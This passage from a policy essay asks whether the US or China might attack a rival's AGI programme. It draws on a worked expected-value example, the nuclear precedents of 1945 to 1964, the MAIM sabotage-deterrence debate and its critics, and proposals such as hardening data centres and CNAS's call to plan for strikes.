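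| The strike is reliable, but the rival partly recovers | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| The strike is reliable, but the rival may not use its advantage | 50 | 40 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| A cyberattack delays the rival a little | 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Leaders who could reliably stop the rival for good might attack even if they thought its AGI would probably not be decisive. If the strike would only delay the rival, they would have to be almost certain that its AGI would be decisive. They would also have to be almost certain if they saw only an even chance that the rival would use its advantage against them, because that halves the expected loss.

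If leaders expected the strike to bring a nuclear war at least as bad as the loss, *W* would be 100 or more, and no belief about AGI, however strong, would justify the strike. But a cyberattack that only delayed the rival would look worthwhile to a leader who thought AGI had just over a one in five chance of being decisive. Evidence that leaders doubt claim four is therefore more reassuring about missile strikes than about sabotage.

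The example leaves out a great deal. Leaders don't multiply probabilities in a crisis, and they may have no good way to estimate *b*. Some would also accept a bad bet to avoid a humiliating surrender, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

Leaders can reasonably join a race on a much weaker belief than they would need to attack. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and going faster by neglecting safety. One of them gets AGI first and gains more than the other. If both think the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk, both are likely to accelerate, even if that benefit isn't decisive. If the risk is larger than the benefit, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path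 to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the contest as a series of such interactions between the United States and China. If both governments start racing because they accept claim three, that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage, the race might lead one of them to accept claim four.

### When the Soviet Union and China were building the bomb

American leaders have twice considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and decided against it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so an attack on the Soviet Union would have been an attempt to preserve a monopoly, which is the more likely kind of attack under the RAND framework.

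Several senior American officers wanted to consider a first strike. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) recounts that General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the New York Times that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. In early 1946 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, said that the only defence against the atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In 1947 a board of officers and civilians that had evaluated the previous year's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country had to be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. Arnold's service stood to gain from a strategy that depended on bombers, but Groves and several of the officers on the board were from outside the air forces.

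Washington knew that atomic bombs worked, so *b* was high by the standards of the AGI debate. President Truman still did not attack, partly because an attack might not have achieved enough. In May 1949 a military study estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make Moscow surrender. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, warned that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia, and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

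In 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war. By then the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device, and attacking was becoming more dangerous every year.

Waiting to strike until just before the Soviet Union had a bomb would not have worked either. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have one by the middle of 1953, but they tested their first the next month.

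In the Chinese case, the advisers disagreed about how large the loss would be. Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than many of his officials were. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Robert Johnson of the State Department then argued in his studies that a nuclear China would change little in Asia, which means a small *L* in the example. On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and the president approved.

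They added that they would look closely at attacking the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI data centres would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun, because the attacker would already be suffering much of the harm that war brings.

American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the October 1964 test showed that it used enriched uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant would not have destroyed the bomb's uranium. AI data centres are easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, but their purpose is harder to confirm.

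Leaders have been less restrained when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares sabotage of AI projects to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. China in 1964 is harder to explain this way, because the United States held back even though China had no bomb yet. But China had a huge army, a nominal alliance with Moscow, and neighbours that Washington wanted to protect.

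Neither case fully tests what leaders would do if they accepted claim four. A Soviet or Chinese bomb would let its owner hurt and constrain the United States, but would not leave Americans unable to resist. A leader who thought a rival's AGI would leave their country unable to resist would fear a far larger loss than Truman or Johnson did, and might accept a worse war to avoid it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

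Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think governments would fear such a loss. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to get sole control of superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage the attempt. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging a data centre. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

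The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that feels threatened acts before its rival's system is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think MAIM doesn't need retaliation, or even certainty about who carried out an attack. A company whose training runs kept failing would have a reason to slow down even if it didn't know which country was responsible.

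MAIM depends on leaders seeing a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and his colleagues concede in a forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, that sole control would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence, which would be hard to achieve. Officials who agreed with Fearon that AGI could not get around nuclear deterrence would have little reason to sabotage a rival's project.

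Hendrycks and Khoja write that many analysts in the American national security establishment know these arguments, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. Some analysts probably do know them, though several of IST's respondents doubted that most of their colleagues did. Analysts who know the arguments may also have failed to convince a president.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. He thinks neither side is now considering a preventive attack, but accepts that this could change if a single obvious threshold appeared.

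Delaney divides the MAIM forecast into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence. If China expects this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole forecast is right.

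The 70 percent is Delaney's estimate of the chance that Chinese leaders will come to believe something close to claim four as AI improves. Lowering it to 20 percent and keeping his other figures would give about 7 percent. His figures also cover attacks far short of war. He thinks China would start with cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables, and would be much less likely to go on to use missiles or detonate nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere.

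### The critics of MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object to almost every part of the idea. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres need so much hardware and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. They add that laboratories have poor security and that states could cut the supply of the best chips for months or years.

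Both sides could be right, because they are describing attacks of different sizes. A few bombs or a good computer virus might set back the leading project without destroying the country's ability to start again. In the worked example, that would mean a high *s* and a low *k*, which favours small-scale sabotage over war.

The critics also doubt that anyone would know when to attack. MAIM's proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that does AI research entirely by itself. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months or years. They add that a vague red line can still work, since no state has blacked out the United States with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond.

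The comparison with a blackout is only partly convincing. A national blackout is rare and visible to everyone. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work could grow for years without a clear point at which a foreign government could say the line had been crossed. Delaney thinks a leader could exploit this by adding computing power in steps too small to justify a war.

Even a credible threat might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its AI programme to avoid an attack loses roughly as much as it would lose in the attack, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful without stopping the race. A country that had to protect its data centres would have less to spend on research. It might also avoid the methods that alarm its rivals most, and if it ignored every warning, other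 states would learn something about its intentions.

The critics' most serious worry is that MAIM would make a war by mistake more likely. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which might create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think that any race to superintelligence would be this dangerous, and that agreed warnings, inspections and escalation steps would reduce the danger. That is a fair answer for governments that already believe claim four. In governments that don't, adopting MAIM could spread the belief, because officers planning the sabotage will want to know why it matters, and the other side's spies will read their plans.

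Russia may have more reason to attack than China does. Delaney notes that China can hope to copy American advances quickly, while Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Studying only what Beijing believes would miss this danger.

### Making an attack less tempting

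Mueller, one of the critics, sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AGI projects into three groups. According to the editors of Kreps and colleagues, a state can protect or hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival with openness and shared technology. Threats of retaliation are a poor deterrent to sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

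Mueller and David Frelinger's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. Inspired by the changes that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop defences against whatever weapons a rival builds with AI's help. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead in the AI race and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

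In the example, *L* is smaller for a country that can withstand a rival's lead. If preparation cut the loss from 100 to 40, even a strike that was 90 percent reliable and averted the whole remaining loss would be worth at most 36, less than the 40 the country would lose in the war. It would have no reason to attack, whatever it believed about AGI before it prepared. This argument requires that preparation be possible, and someone who fully accepts claim four thinks no preparation would let a country resist.

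Mazarr proposes a wider plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so it never fell far behind. It would also disperse and harden its data centres, protect its infrastructure and prepare the public to cope with disruption. He considers this last part the most important.

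Mazarr admits that the two governments don't trust each other enough for promises to solve the problem. His main assumption is that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment will give one country the chance to dominate. He expects AI to advance more slowly in biology and strategic decision-making, for example, than in some other fields, and he expects many discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing. If he is wrong about the pace, a country that kept a promise of restraint could fall behind its rival.

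Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants them to be hard to attack, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race would build data centres without the strongest cybersecurity and in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

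Hardening data centres should reduce the temptation to attack them once the work is finished. If it lowered a missile strike's chance of success from 90 to 50 percent, the value of *b* needed to justify the strike would rise from 0.44 to 0.8. If it lowered the cyberattack's chance from 50 to 10 percent, *b* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The danger is during the years of construction, when a rival that saw the work might conclude that this was its last chance to strike, as Germany's leaders did in 1914 when they watched Russia rearm. Mazarr's promises of restraint would be most useful in those years, but also hardest to believe.

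### Has anyone in government proposed strikes?

The most explicit recent discussion of attacking Chinese data centres came from Jacob Stokes of the think tank CNAS, who worked on national security in the Obama White House. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, he recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The options he wants it to consider include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the system is finished.

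At an online event the following week, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would also have to decide which sites to hit and with what, and consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called the idea of striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future "the height of recklessness".

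Stokes asked for preparation and did not say that the United States should attack. He doesn't seem to believe claim four either. CNAS finds that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. It also concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. Stokes can want a plan for a strike without expecting to need it. Armed forces plan for many wars that nobody wants; around 1930, for example, the US Army had a plan for a war with Britain that included invading Canada.

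No serving American or Chinese official seems to have publicly proposed strikes on a rival's AGI programme, though this is weak evidence that neither country would strike. Data centres are already military targets in ordinary wars. Iranian strikes on Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 hit data centres that belonged to Amazon. Iran was fighting a war with the United States, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

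Some of the preparation that Stokes wants has already begun outside government. RAND runs a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute national security crisis that also signals larger changes to come. Someone plays the national security adviser and leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how the United States should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one such scenario, called Two Moonshots. Officials can learn from these games which questions they can't yet answer, but the games are a poor guide to whether a president would order an attack, because the players don't face the consequences of a real war.
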